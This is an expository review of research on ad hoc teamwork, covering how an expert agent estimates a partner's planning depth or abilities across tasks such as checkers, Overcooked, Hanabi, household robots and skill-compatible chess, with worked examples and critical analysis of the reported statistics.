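In the general form of their method, Jin and colleagues simplify planning further by having the expert value each action as though all the players would learn one another's types before the next move. The expert therefore gives an action no credit for revealing what the partner can do. In the Wall of Fire, such an expert would assume that it could wait one move and learn the partner's type anyway. Waiting loses one coin if the partner is capable, while entering loses 2 points if it is not. The expert would therefore enter only if the chance of a capable partner were above about 1 in 50, when the true break-even point is 1 in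 750. With equal starting weights the chance is 80%, so the simplification does no harm here. It could matter in tasks where the expert could test the partner's planning depth at little loss, but the test has no other benefit.

The planning method that Albrecht and colleagues analyse follows every possible future and updates the belief about the partner along each one, so its estimate of an action's value includes the benefit of revealing the partner's type. The amount of computation grows exponentially with factors such as the number of players and actions, so in practice designers have to limit or approximate it.

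### When the partner's goal is also unknown

Everything so far assumes that the expert knows what its partner wants. If it does not, a retreat from the fire could also mean that the partner sees the coins but does not value them.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates an agent's goals and computing limits together. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two stars in a maze. It goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but to the blue one when the route to the orange star requires a longer search. Fixed preferences can explain both choices only if the agent's search is limited.

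The usual alternative is the *Boltzmann model*, in which an agent makes random errors, with larger errors less likely. The model accounts for the size of an error but not for how hard it is to avoid. Retreating at the Wall of Fire gives up almost 1,500 points, so a Boltzmann agent should rarely do it, whereas a 2-move planner retreats every time.

Jacob and colleagues use *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and still return a usable answer. They can therefore use one long run to work out what an agent with any smaller budget would have chosen, just as one search by Jin and colleagues' expert covers all the shallower depths. In a maze with five exits, they simulated agents that planned 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. Their model recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new situations, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for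 a model that gave everyone a depth of 20. The test favoured their model because the simulated agents planned in exactly the way it assumed.

For human chess, the model estimated larger budgets when players were stronger, faced stronger opponents or had more time per move. These estimates are plausible but hardly improved the predictions. The model predicted 44.2% of moves with a separate budget for each level of player strength, compared with 43.6% with one fixed budget for everyone. Jacob and colleagues fitted the budgets to about 75,000 recorded moves, whereas an ad hoc teammate may see only a few dozen.

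*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, a 2020 paper on inferring goals during a task, takes another approach. Its observer treats the other agent's current plan as hidden and assumes the agent may revise it. A wrong turn can then result from an unfinished plan rather than a different goal.

### When the partner's depth changes

A player in Jin and colleagues' games keeps the same type throughout, but people do not seem to plan this way. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) gave people 90 phone puzzles in which they had to draw a path through all the gems on a grid without crossing any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, but others required planning for as many as eight gems at once. The study compared the first attempts of 65 participants with those of eight planners,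 which looked between one and eight gems ahead.

In each group of puzzles, the planner that best matched the participants was the shallowest one that could solve those puzzles. The comparison combines all the participants, so it does not show that each individual adapted this way. It does suggest that an expert should be careful with evidence from easy situations, because a person who looks one step ahead when that is enough may look five steps ahead when the task requires it.

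How far ahead players search also changes with experience. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) models experienced players of a four-in-a-row game as searching about five moves ahead, based on people who had played for hours. Newcomers to a game search much less deeply, as the title indicates.

The softer update adapts slowly to such changes. Suppose a partner plays ten moves as a 2-move planner and then starts to plan eight moves ahead. If the 8-move type incurred the maximum loss on each of those ten moves, its total loss is 5. The expert will not prefer this type until the 2-move type has accumulated as much loss, which takes at least another ten moves.

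The exact update can fail completely. Albrecht and colleagues consider a partner that is randomly assigned one of two types each round, one that always chooses action A and one that always chooses B. Once the partner has chosen both actions, each type has been wrong at least once, so both weights are zero. Adding up the probabilities instead of multiplying them avoids this, but the belief may never become certain. If the partner always chooses A and the alternative type chooses A half the time, the true type gains 1 each round and the alternative gains 0.5, so the belief settles at 2/3 and 1/3. Albrecht and colleagues prove that adding works if the types act without randomness and never choose the same action. Search depths don't meet the second condition, because planners of different depths often choose the same action.

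*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a variant of the *fixed-share* algorithm. Such algorithms revise the weight on each type after each action, then move a small part of the total weight back to the other types. A type that has predicted badly for a long time can therefore regain weight within a few moves. The types here are groups of learned strategies, but the same rule would work with a list of search depths.

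### When depth is the wrong measure

Jin and colleagues' method also relies on a single ordering of ability, though a deeper planner need not be better at every task. Eluchans and colleagues found that a planner that looks six gems ahead may fail at a puzzle that a five-gem planner solves, because the shortest path through six gems can lead to a dead end later. The six-gem planner can still simulate the five-gem planner by considering only five gems, and Jin and colleagues' method needs only this ability to simulate weaker partners. The method does not cover partners that lack different skills, such as one that cannot open doors and another that cannot carry loads.

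Even a partner's own account of its planning can be misleading, as research on language models shows. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. For 14 of these models, they had the complete reasoning written before each move, which they used another language model to turn into a tree of the moves considered. The deepest line in a tree averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model. Earlier research on the same game, using a different method, had estimated 4 to 6 moves for people.

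Chen and colleagues then tested which parts of these trees explained the moves. For every model they could analyse, a formula that used only the position after the model's own next move predicted its choice better than one that used the whole tree. In the 1,748 turns where only one formula was right, the one-move formula was right 1,236 times.

The researchers also removed parts of the written reasoning from three models and had them choose again. Without the passages about the move it had originally chosen, a model chose a different move in 32% to 60% of cases. When they put back only the passages about the original move and its immediate consequences, the figure fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the passages about later moves as well reduced it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

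An expert that estimated such a partner's depth from its written reasoning would probably overestimate it. Jin and colleagues' method avoids this error because it uses only the partner's moves. In this game, models that considered more candidate moves tended to win more often, but among models that considered equally many, those that looked further ahead did not. An expert choosing from a list of search depths would probably treat nearly all these partners as 1-move planners and miss the differences in how many candidate moves they consider.

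## How much does estimating the partner's ability gain in a full game?

Jin and colleagues also tested their method in checkers, a far more complex game than the two grid tasks. All the players searched to a fixed depth, so the method's assumptions about the partner were correct. Even so, the gain was small and hard to distinguish from chance.

In this version of checkers, two players share one side and take turns moving its pieces. Each team pairs an expert with a novice that has a different search depth, and the depths of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give six possible pairs. A team loses when it has no pieces or no legal moves left. Jin and colleagues stopped a game after 120 moves, or after 40 moves without any rewards, and declared the team with more points the winner. The players didn't account for these limits when planning.

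A team's *score* is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of games. If there are no draws, a score of 26% means 63 wins in 100 games. An average game of checkers lasts about 50 moves, counting both sides, so the expert would see its partner move only 12 or 13 times.

### A direct match

In the first experiment, a team with a capability-aware expert played a team with an oblivious one. The two experts had the same search depth, as did the two novices. The margins in the last column are calculated from the number of games and are not from Jin and colleagues.

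| Difference in depth between expert and novice | Games | Score of the capability-aware team | Standard error (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 480 | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 320 | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 160 | 4.4% | 7.9% |
| All | 960 | 3.3% | 3.2% |

Each game counts as 1, 0 or −1, so a score's standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is at most 1 divided by the square root of the number of games. The usual rule of thumb is to rule out chance only when a score is at least about two standard errors from zero. The overall score of 3.3%, a lead of about 32 wins in 960 games, is only about one standard error from zero.

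Draws would reduce the standard error, but nearly three quarters of the games would have to be draws for 3.3% to pass this test. That is unlikely when unfinished games go to the team with more points.

Jin and colleagues note that the advantage tends to be larger when the players' depths differ more, which would make sense if the oblivious expert then mispredicts its partner more often. The scores are too uncertain to confirm the trend. The highest score, for a depth difference of 4, is only 5.4 points above the score for a difference of 2, with a standard error of up to 7.2 points.

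If the true advantage is 3.3%, an experiment might need about 7,200 games for an 80% chance of detecting it. Developers of chess programs have the same difficulty detecting small improvements. *Fishtest Mathematics*, part of the documentation for the open-source chess program Stockfish, describes a sequential test that aims to establish as quickly as possible whether a change makes a significant difference.

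### Five ways to treat the partner

Jin and colleagues then compared five kinds of expert, each paired with an oblivious novice. The opponent was a single player that made all of its side's moves and searched to the same depth as either the team's novice or its expert.

| What the expert assumes about its partner | Score against a player of the novice's depth | Score against a player of the expert's depth | Overall |
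|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its true depth | 25.3% | −14.5% | 5.4% |
| Starts with equal weights for all depths up to its own and updates them | 26.0% | −21.2% | 2.4% |
| Starts with the same equal weights and never updates them | 19.0% | −18.3% | 0.3% |
| Treats it as an opponent | 15.2% | −17.8% | −1.3% |
| Assumes it is equally capable (oblivious) | 12.8% | −17.7% | −2.4% |

An expert that knows its partner's true depth gains 7.8 points over one that ignores the difference, and an expert that estimates the depth gains 4.8. An expert that allows for a weaker partner but never updates its weights already gains 2.7, so more than half of the 4.8 does not come from learning.

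The expert that treats its partner as an opponent expects the novice to choose the worst move for the team. It therefore avoids any position that such a move could ruin, even if the novice would never make that move. It scored only 1.1 points more than the oblivious expert, which expects the novice to choose the best move.

The standard errors, calculated as before, show which of these differences are likely to be real. The published table lists 600 games per kind of expert against each opponent, so the difference between two experts' scores has a standard error of up to 5.8 points against one opponent and up to 4.1 points overall.

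Estimating the partner's depth helped most clearly against the weaker opponent. There, the capability-aware expert, which makes this estimate, scored 26.0%, about twice the oblivious expert's 12.8%. The difference is 2.3 standard errors and corresponds to about 40 more wins in 600 games. Against the stronger opponent, the capability-aware expert scored 3.5 points lower than the oblivious one, but that is only 0.6 standard errors, so it is not good evidence that estimating depth does harm. The benefit does seem to depend on the opponent, since it was 16.7 points greater against the weaker one, a difference of about two standard errors.

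The expert that estimates its partner's ability scored 4.8 points higher overall than the oblivious expert, a difference of only 1.2 standard errors. Combining this result with the direct match, a separate experiment, gives about 1.6 standard errors. Even the advantage of knowing the true depth is 1.9 standard errors, and the overall scores of experts in neighbouring rows of the table all differ by less than one standard error.

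These margins may be too wide, because Jin and colleagues' description of the experiment implies 1,200 games per opponent instead of 600. With 1,200 games, knowing the true depth would have an overall advantage of 2.7 standard errors, but estimating it would still have an advantage of only 1.7.

### Learning too late

Jin and colleagues suggest that the capability-aware expert did badly against the stronger opponent because it mispredicted the novice before its belief had settled. A strong opponent is more likely than a weak one to turn an early mistake into a win before the team can recover. This would explain why knowing the true depth from the start, rather than estimating it, gained 6.7 points against the stronger opponent but made almost no difference against the weaker one.

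The result for the expert that never updates its weights counts against this explanation. That expert starts with the same belief as the expert that learns and stays uncertain for the whole game, yet it scored −18.3% against the stronger opponent, compared with −21.2% for the expert that learns. If uncertainty alone caused the losses, it should have done at least as badly.

The learning expert may instead have become confident in the wrong depth, since a single unexpected move can almost rule out the correct depth. But the two scores differ by only half a standard error, so the difference may be due to chance. Finding out would require recording the expert's belief after every move and comparing it with how the game went.

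Jin and colleagues also tested two kinds of team in which both players adapt. In the first, each player estimated its partner's depth but assumed that the partner was oblivious. In the second, each player also took account of how its partner's beliefs were changing. The first kind scored 21.0% against the weaker opponent and −21.8% against the stronger one, an average of −0.4%. The second scored 27.0% and −19.7%, an average of 3.7%.

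The players' beliefs were fairly accurate by the end of the game in both kinds of team. Jin and colleagues measured this as a typical distance between the believed depth and the correct one:

deviation = √( Σ p(d) (d − d\*)² )

Here p(d) is the probability the player gives to depth d, and d\* is the correct depth. The expert's final deviation averaged about 1.1 moves. With equal weights at the start of the game, it would average about 2.4 over the six pairs.

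Jin and colleagues attribute the difference in score to wrong beliefs earlier in the game, since both kinds of team ended with similar beliefs. They argue that the team may already have lost by the time a belief becomes accurate. This is plausible, but the difference of 4.1 points is only one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

Late moves may also reveal little about how many moves ahead a player looks. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, a model that looks three moves ahead fitted people's choices slightly worse overall than one that looks one move ahead. The difference largely disappeared towards the end of a game, possibly because fewer moves are left to consider, which makes a deeper search easier. An expert that misjudges a partner early may therefore have few good chances to correct the mistake.

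### Playing again with the same partner

The expert in the checkers experiments starts every game with equal weights, even if it has just played with the same partner. Jin and colleagues expect that if it kept its belief from one game to the next, it would eventually do as well as an expert that knows the true depth, but they did not test this.

The overall scores roughly indicate how much repeated play could help. Having to learn the partner's depth reduces the score by 3.0 points. If the expert had to learn it only in the first of N games, its average advantage over an oblivious expert would be 7.8 − 3.0/N points, which is 4.8 points for a single game and about 7 for four. All these figures have the large margins of error described above.

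Better evidence that repeated play helps comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a limited number of hints. The highest score is 25. Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022) paired an adaptive agent with seven different partners in turn in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*. The agent had a list of six strategies, none of which was its current partner's. It worked out which one best explained the partner's moves and then played that strategy itself. Once a game had ended with a score above zero, the agent used its final choice of strategy from the start of later games.

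Averaged over the seven partners, the score was 11.6 with no earlier games, 13.5 after one and 14.4 after four. Using the best strategy on the list for each partner would have averaged 15.6, so one earlier game made up nearly half of the shortfall. Unlike the differences in the checkers scores, these are far too large to be due to chance. The standard error for each partner is only about 0.1, and the score rose with every partner after one game and again after four. However, the partners differed mainly in their playing conventions, such as which hints they preferred, rather than in search depth.

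Zand and colleagues also found that in many games with a score of zero, the agent had ended up with the strategy on its list that best suited the partner. In some, it may have identified that strategy too late, as Jin and colleagues suspect happened in checkers. In others, even that strategy may have been too different from the partner's.

Learning a player's search depth from its past moves is an older idea than ad hoc teamwork. In *The M\* Algorithm*, Carmel and Markovitch (1994) describe a program that did this for opponents in competitive games and could also learn how an opponent evaluates positions. It needed only a few examples to predict a fixed opponent almost perfectly, provided it had access to all the position features the opponent used. They also showed that an inaccurate model can do harm. *online papers*, an annotated reading list on game-playing programs, summarises their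 1993 experiments with tic-tac-toe and checkers. A perfect model of the opponent helped most when the program was the stronger player, and overestimating the opponent's strength made the program play worse.

Repeated play helps much less if the agent has no list of candidates. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) measured how quickly trained Hanabi agents adapt to unfamiliar partners. All the leading methods it tested needed millions of interactions to adapt well, because they had not been trained to adapt quickly.

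Early mistakes can also have lasting effects when the partner adapts, even if the agent soon identifies the partner's type. In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019) gave an agent different starting beliefs in 78 repeated two-player games, with matches of up to 10,000 rounds. The starting belief affected the agent's long-term payoff because it influenced the agent's first actions, and the other player adapted to those actions. An agent that planned far enough ahead could steer play back towards better outcomes.

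Albrecht and colleagues found that the agent consistently earned more when it gave extra starting weight to the types with which it could earn the most. This suggests that equal starting weights, which Jin and colleagues used in checkers, are not always the best choice. Most of these games involved some conflict of interest, though, so the results may not apply fully to teams.

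## How can the expert tell what its partner is unable to do?

A single scale such as search depth cannot describe partners that lack different skills. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues therefore describe a partner by a *capability vector*, a list of abilities each marked 1 if the partner has it and 0 if not. If the partner attempts an action without the necessary ability, the action has no effect. The expert knows the goal and the rewards but has to infer the vector. Because the abilities belong to the partner and not to the task, the expert can infer the vector in one task and use it in another.

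### Guess, simulate and compare

The method, CE-CM (Capability Estimation via Contextual Models), works as follows:

1. The pair completes a task, and the expert records the sequence of situations.
2. The expert draws a random capability vector as a guess about its partner.
3. A planner works out the best joint plan for a partner with those abilities and simulates it.
4. If the simulated sequence is close enough to the recorded one, the expert keeps the guess. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times (500 in the experiments).
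5. The expert adds the kept guesses to those from earlier tasks and averages them. If the average for an ability is above 0.5, the expert assumes that the partner has it.
6. The expert uses this estimate to plan the next task for both agents, but carries out only its own part.

Statisticians call this approach *approximate Bayesian computation*. The expert never has to calculate how probable the recorded sequence is under each vector, which would take too much computation here.

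### A worked example with three abilities

Suppose the partner can carry dishes and reach a high shelf but cannot wash. Each job adds 1 to a plan's total if the partner does it and 2 if the expert does it, so the best plan, the one with the lowest total, gives the partner every job it can do. The first task is to carry a bowl to the sink and wash it. The partner carries the bowl and the expert washes it. The expert tries each of the eight possible vectors once and keeps those for which the best plan divides the work in exactly this way.

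| Guess (carry, wash, reach) | Predicted division of work | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) | Partner carries and washes | No |
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | Partner carries, expert washes | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | Expert carries, partner washes | No |
| (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | Expert carries and washes | No |

The averages are 1 for carrying, 0 for washing and 0.5 for reaching, which the task did not involve. Because 0.5 is not above the threshold, the expert assumes its partner cannot reach the shelf.

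The second task is to carry a plate to the cupboard and put it on the high shelf. The partner carries the plate, and when the expert tries to put it on the shelf, the partner stops the expert and does it itself. This fits two guesses, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The expert has now kept four guesses, which average 1 for carrying, 1/4 for washing and 3/4 for reaching, so its estimate is correct.

The average for washing has risen from 0 to 1/4, although the second task gave no evidence about it, because CE-CM pools the kept guesses from all tasks, including new ones that contradict earlier evidence. The effect can be larger with the settings that Tisnikar and colleagues used in their household experiments, where each guess includes an ability with probability 0.8. With 500 guesses per task, the expert in this example would keep about 80 after the first task, none of which include washing. After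 the second task it would keep about 320 more, of which about 256 include washing. The average for washing would then be 0.64, so the expert would give the washing to a partner that cannot do it. Discarding any guess that doesn't fit an earlier task would prevent this.

### The household experiments

Tisnikar and colleagues first tested CE-CM in TidyUP, a simulated apartment with five rooms, where a robot and a simulated human clean four objects and put them away. The robot can do everything and has to learn what the human can do. The capability vector records 20 abilities: whether the human can enter each room, and pick up, put down and wash things there. Washing is possible only in the kitchen, so the abilities to wash in the other four rooms never affect behaviour, and the robot can only guess whether the human has them.

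The less capable human can go anywhere but handles objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. The more capable one can do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. Each of the 20 runs consisted of five tasks.

The robot's estimates were nearly error-free within five tasks. The human could correct any action that conflicted with its own plan. The share of actions it corrected fell from about 75% to below 30% with the more capable human and below 5% with the less capable one. Some of the remaining corrections concerned only the order of the work. By the end, the robot's and the human's plans agreed on who should do what in over 75% of cases with the more capable human and over 95% with the less capable one.

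The experiments included two simpler robots. An optimistic robot, like the oblivious expert, assumed that the human could do everything and never revised this assumption. A pessimistic robot credited the human with an ability only after seeing the human use it. The pessimistic robot learned more slowly than CE-CM, and it also needed rules linking each observed action to the abilities that action requires. TidyUP has such rules, but many tasks do not.

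As in the Wall of Fire, the safer starting assumption depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Knowing When Not to Help* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for robots that assist people with limited movement. A robot that underestimates a person's reach may fetch a sandwich ingredient the person could have reached safely, which is intrusive and reduces their independence. A robot that overestimates it may leave the person to fail or get hurt.

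### Fewer impossible assignments in the kitchen

CE-CM did less well in a version of *Overcooked*, the cooking game that Carroll and colleagues also used. Players choose whole steps, such as "get tomato" or "chop". Three kitchens and three recipes make nine tasks, and the expert learned from five before planning the other four. The capability vector has ten entries. One type of simulated partner could not handle vegetables, another could not cut or deliver, and a third could not handle plates or deliver.

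After five tasks, the expert misjudged 18% to 20% of its partner's abilities. The partner that cannot handle vegetables and the one that cannot handle plates or deliver each lack three of the ten abilities, so assuming that either could do everything would give an error of 30%. CE-CM therefore reduced the number of errors from three to about two.

The better estimates hardly changed how often the partner corrected the expert, although corrections fell modestly with the partner that could not handle plates or deliver. Many plans for making a dish are about equally good, so an expert that knows its partner's limits still doesn't know which plan the partner will follow. But CE-CM substantially reduced the share of impossible actions that the expert assigned to its partner, such as chopping by a partner that cannot chop. Its plans for the four new tasks also contained more feasible actions than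 the optimistic baseline's.

Part of this gain may come from a difference in planning methods. The CE-CM expert used a search that excluded impossible actions, while the optimistic baseline followed a policy trained for a fully capable partner. Tisnikar and colleagues argue that a search that assumed a fully capable partner would behave much like this policy, but they did not test this.

### Inability, preference or another good plan

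Suppose the expert sees its partner leave a blanket on the couch. The partner may be unable to lift it, may dislike the job, or may have chosen one of several equally good plans. In TidyUP, moving the blanket takes the same effort for both agents, so a plan that leaves it to the robot can be as good as one that gives it to the human.

CE-CM rules out unknown preferences by assuming that both agents know the reward function, including any preferences about who does what. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer cannot uniquely separate an agent's behaviour into what it wants and how it plans, even after watching it in many environments. Favouring simple explanations does not solve this. The result concerns flawed planning, but missing abilities create a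 similar ambiguity.

A partner may avoid a job because it is unable to do it or because it dislikes it. Suppose the job takes x units of effort from the expert and 1 unit from an able partner, whose dislike of the job counts as an unknown k extra units. If the partner wants the lowest total, it takes the job when 1 + k is less than x. An able partner that avoids the job when x is 2 must therefore have a k of at least 1, and one that avoids it when x is 10 must have a k of at least 9. A partner that is unable to do the job would avoid it at any x. Repeated avoidance therefore makes inability more plausible but cannot prove it, whereas a single success shows that the partner can do the job at least sometimes.

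Whether the partner is unable to do a job or merely dislikes it does not affect the expert's plan as long as the partner would avoid the job either way. The difference matters when the expert cannot do the job itself, because a partner that dislikes the job might then agree to do it.

*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) points out that mistakes about ability can also lead to mistakes about goals. If a shopper wants a bottle of cleaning fluid but cannot pick it up, a robot that assumes she can will conclude that the bottle is not on her list.

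### Allowing for several good plans

Tisnikar and colleagues developed a variant, CE-CM-Div, for partners that may choose among several plans. For each guess, the planner produces up to 50 plans that pass through sufficiently different situations. The expert keeps the guess if at least one plan is close to what it observed.

If the partner can lift the blanket, the simulated plans can include one in which the partner moves it and one in which the expert does. When the partner leaves the blanket in place, CE-CM may wrongly reject the guess that the partner can lift it, because CE-CM simulated only the plan in which the partner moves the blanket. CE-CM-Div keeps that guess, but also keeps the guess that the partner cannot lift the blanket. The expert therefore avoids a false conclusion but does not learn which guess is true.

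Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games of *Overcooked* by 15 people to test both methods on human behaviour. Each person played five games under each of the three sets of restrictions. The screen listed the actions the player could not take and showed the computer assistant's next action, which the player could override. Everyone used the same strategy on some tasks, but strategies varied widely on others.

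CE-CM typically kept fewer than 10 of its guesses per task and often could not update its estimate at all. CE-CM-Div had kept between 120 and 175 after five tasks. The table shows the share of abilities each method got wrong. The last column, calculated from the list of abilities, shows the error of an expert that assumes its partner can do everything.

| What the player could not do | CE-CM | CE-CM-Div | Assuming full ability |
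|---|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

(The 0.40 assumes that a player who cannot cut also lacks the two separate abilities to use a knife. Otherwise it would be 0.20.)

CE-CM-Div is much more accurate than CE-CM, but barely more accurate than assuming that people can do everything. Accuracy counts all errors equally, although their effects can be very different. An expert that wrongly thinks its partner cannot chop takes on extra work, while one that wrongly thinks its partner can deliver may wait for a delivery that never happens.

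The assistant in these games followed a fixed policy meant for fully capable partners, and the researchers estimated the players' abilities from the recordings afterwards. Nobody played with an expert that used the estimates, so the study does not show whether CE-CM-Div would have helped the players.

### A test with robots that carry things together

In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CE-CM-Div on simulated pairs of robots that carry an object together. One robot has hidden limits, such as a joint that moves too slowly. The other robot, the helper, watches eight recordings of this robot working with another partner. The helper then takes that partner's place in a new task, where obstacles block the direct path.

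| What the helper knows about the limits | Rod on a flat surface | Fixed robot arms | Arms on moving bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the recordings | 52% | 0% | 26% |
| CE-CM-Div's estimate | 56% | 44% | 37% |
| Estimate by Ye and colleagues | 93% | 85% | 63% |
| The true limits | 96% | 89% | 70% |

(Each figure is the success rate in 27 trials.)

Estimating the partner's limits accurately made a large difference here, but CE-CM-Div did not estimate them well. With fixed arms, its average error was 0.074 after one recording and still 0.074 after eight. Always guessing "no limits" would have given the same error, because the three test robots had one, one and two of the 18 possible limits.

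CE-CM-Div uses only the sequence of situations. When two robots carry a beam and one cannot move in a certain way, the other can compensate, so the beam's path may show little about that limit. Ye and colleagues also use the actions of both robots. For each possible set of limits, their method calculates how both robots would probably act and compares this with what the robots did. With fixed arms, leaving out the other robot's actions roughly doubled the error.

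The test favoured the new method because Ye and colleagues generated the recordings with the model of behaviour that their method assumes. They also had to adapt CE-CM-Div, which was designed for tasks with separate steps rather than continuous motion.

### What if the partner does not correct mistakes?

CE-CM assumes that the partner knows both agents' true abilities and corrects the expert whenever the expert's actions conflict with the plan those abilities require. A real novice may not know what the expert can do or may misjudge its own limits. It may also fail to correct the expert because it assumes the expert knows best.

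In the worked example, the expert would not have learned that its partner could reach the shelf if the partner hadn't stopped it from putting the plate up. If the partner had let it continue, the expert would have kept (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) after the second task, and the average for reaching would have fallen from 1/2 to 1/4, making the expert more confident in its mistake.

Corrections also stop bad actions before they do harm. In TidyUP, the human corrected about three quarters of the robot's actions at the start. CE-CM offers no protection during the first task, because it revises its estimate only after a task is complete. An expert that entered the Wall of Fire with an optimistic assumption and updated it only after the task would lose all 20 points before it learned anything. Jin and colleagues' expert instead updates after every move. The experiments therefore do not show that CE-CM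 can prevent harm in a first encounter with a partner that does not correct mistakes.

Lee and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that each agent knows only its own abilities. They treat an ability as the probability that an action succeeds and estimate it by counting:

estimated ability = successes / (successes + failures)

The counts start with a few imaginary attempts that represent the initial assumption. For example, nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure give an estimate of 0.9, and three real failures lower it to 9/13, or about 0.69. Either agent can also signal that it cannot do something. A person can indicate an item that they want but cannot pick up, and the robot can hover over one that it cannot grasp. The robot earns an additional reward when the person has an accurate idea of what the robot can do.

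Lee and colleagues tested this with 28 people, who each worked with a real robot over five rounds to collect the items on a shopping list. Only the person knew the list. The person could not pick up cleaning fluid, and the robot could not pick up sweets. Half the participants worked with a robot that tried to infer the list but did not model abilities. After four exclusions, the teams whose robot did model abilities scored significantly higher on average over the last three rounds (p = 0.002). The people in these teams also reported more trust in the robot (p = 0.037). The comparison does not separate the effect of estimating the person's abilities from the effect of the additional reward.

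Counting works only if the partner tries and fails, or signals that it cannot do something. If it quietly avoids a job, the expert can ask it to try. Liu and colleagues' robot asks a person to move an arm into chosen positions and records whether each attempt succeeds. It picks the positions from which it expects to learn the most, usually near the estimated limit of the person's reach. If the person really tries, the results make it much clearer whether they are unable to reach a position or just avoid it.

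Asking has limits too, because trying every position would be tiring and possibly dangerous. Within 20 requests, the overlap between the estimated and actual reach was about 0.50, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the two are equally large, they share about two thirds of their area, so the robot still has to be careful near the limit of its partner's reach.

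### When the partner's abilities change

CE-CM also assumes that abilities stay the same from task to task. Tisnikar and colleagues tested one exception in *Overcooked* by replacing a simulated partner that could not cut or deliver with one that could not handle plates or deliver after five tasks. The error fell to about 0.1 after the change. They attribute this to the expert keeping many guesses instead of a single estimate.

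The adaptation may have been this quick only because the history was short. The published algorithm never discards old guesses, so a long history slows it down. If the partner lost an ability after 50 tasks, the average for that ability would take another 50 tasks to fall to 0.5, even with clear evidence and the same number of guesses kept per task. Jin and colleagues' softer update and the counts that Lee and colleagues use have the same weakness. Giving recent evidence more weight would speed up adaptation but also make the estimate more sensitive to chance.

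The experiment did not cover gradual changes, such as fatigue or learning. A tired person may still be able to carry a box but drop it more often. Marking the ability as 1 or 0 cannot represent this change, but the expert can track it by estimating a probability of success and giving older evidence less weight.

Improvement is harder to notice than decline. A partner that loses an ability will fail at jobs the expert gives it, but a partner that has learned to wash dishes cannot show this if the expert always washes them. The expert would have to leave the job to its partner occasionally, preferably when a failure would do little harm. An expert that underestimates a human partner could also help too much and so contribute to the inability it assumed. Liu and colleagues warn that a robot that helps too often may contribute to "learned non-use", in which patients stop using a limb that they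 could still use.

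## Can a strong agent play so that a weaker one can carry on from its moves?

An estimate of the partner's ability helps only if the expert acts on it. In chess, the expert may skip the strongest move because its partner would probably follow it with a mistake. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade and colleagues built chess programs that do this. They call a strong program *skill-compatible* if it plays better with a weak partner than a leading chess engine would in its place.

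Their leading engine is Leela, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. In the setting they used, it has an Elo rating of about 3050. Elo ratings compare players' strength, and a player rated 400 points above another should score about 91% against them. Leela was among the leading engines at the time, but by October 2026 the strongest was Stockfish 18, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026).

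The weak partner is Maia 1100, one of nine Maia models for ratings from 1100 to 1900. Maia is a version of Leela trained on human games to play the most human-like move, not the best one (Microsoft, *The human side of AI for chess*). Maia 1100 predicts just over half the moves of players rated 1100, according to Maia Chess' *introducing maia*. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) later covered the different skill levels with a single model.

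### Two team games

Each team consists of a strong program and a weak one, which cannot consult each other. In the coin-flip game, a coin toss before each move decides which of the two makes it. In *hand and brain*, the strong program is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weak program is the hand and must move a piece of that type. It draws its move at random from Maia's probabilities, so the brain cannot predict the move with certainty.

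The opposing team is always Leela and Maia, so the teams differ only in their strong player. Any advantage must come from how that player plays with and against the two Maias. The programs don't need to estimate their partner's ability, because Hamade and colleagues designed them for Maia 1100.

### When the best move is the wrong one

Suppose the strong program in the coin-flip game can either sacrifice a piece or exchange one. After the sacrifice, the team has a 90% chance of winning if its next move is right and 30% if it is wrong. Maia finds the right move one time in four. After the exchange, the chances are 75% and 65%, and Maia finds the right move four times in five. The strong program always finds the right move in either case. The table ignores the opponents' reply for now.

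| Move | If the strong program moves next | If Maia moves next | Average over the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 90% | 45% | 67.5% |
| Exchange | 75% | 73% | 74% |

An engine that plans as though it would make every move itself chooses the sacrifice, the best joint plan, but the best response to its partner, Maia, is the exchange. The sacrifice would be better if Maia found the follow-up at least 47% of the time, or if Maia made fewer than about 35% of the team's moves.

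### Three ways to build a compatible player

The simplest design, the *tree agent*, combines Maia with Monte Carlo tree search, which the checkers players also used. Maia suggests moves for the search and estimates who is winning, so the search mostly explores moves that an 1100-rated player would make and needs no strong engine.

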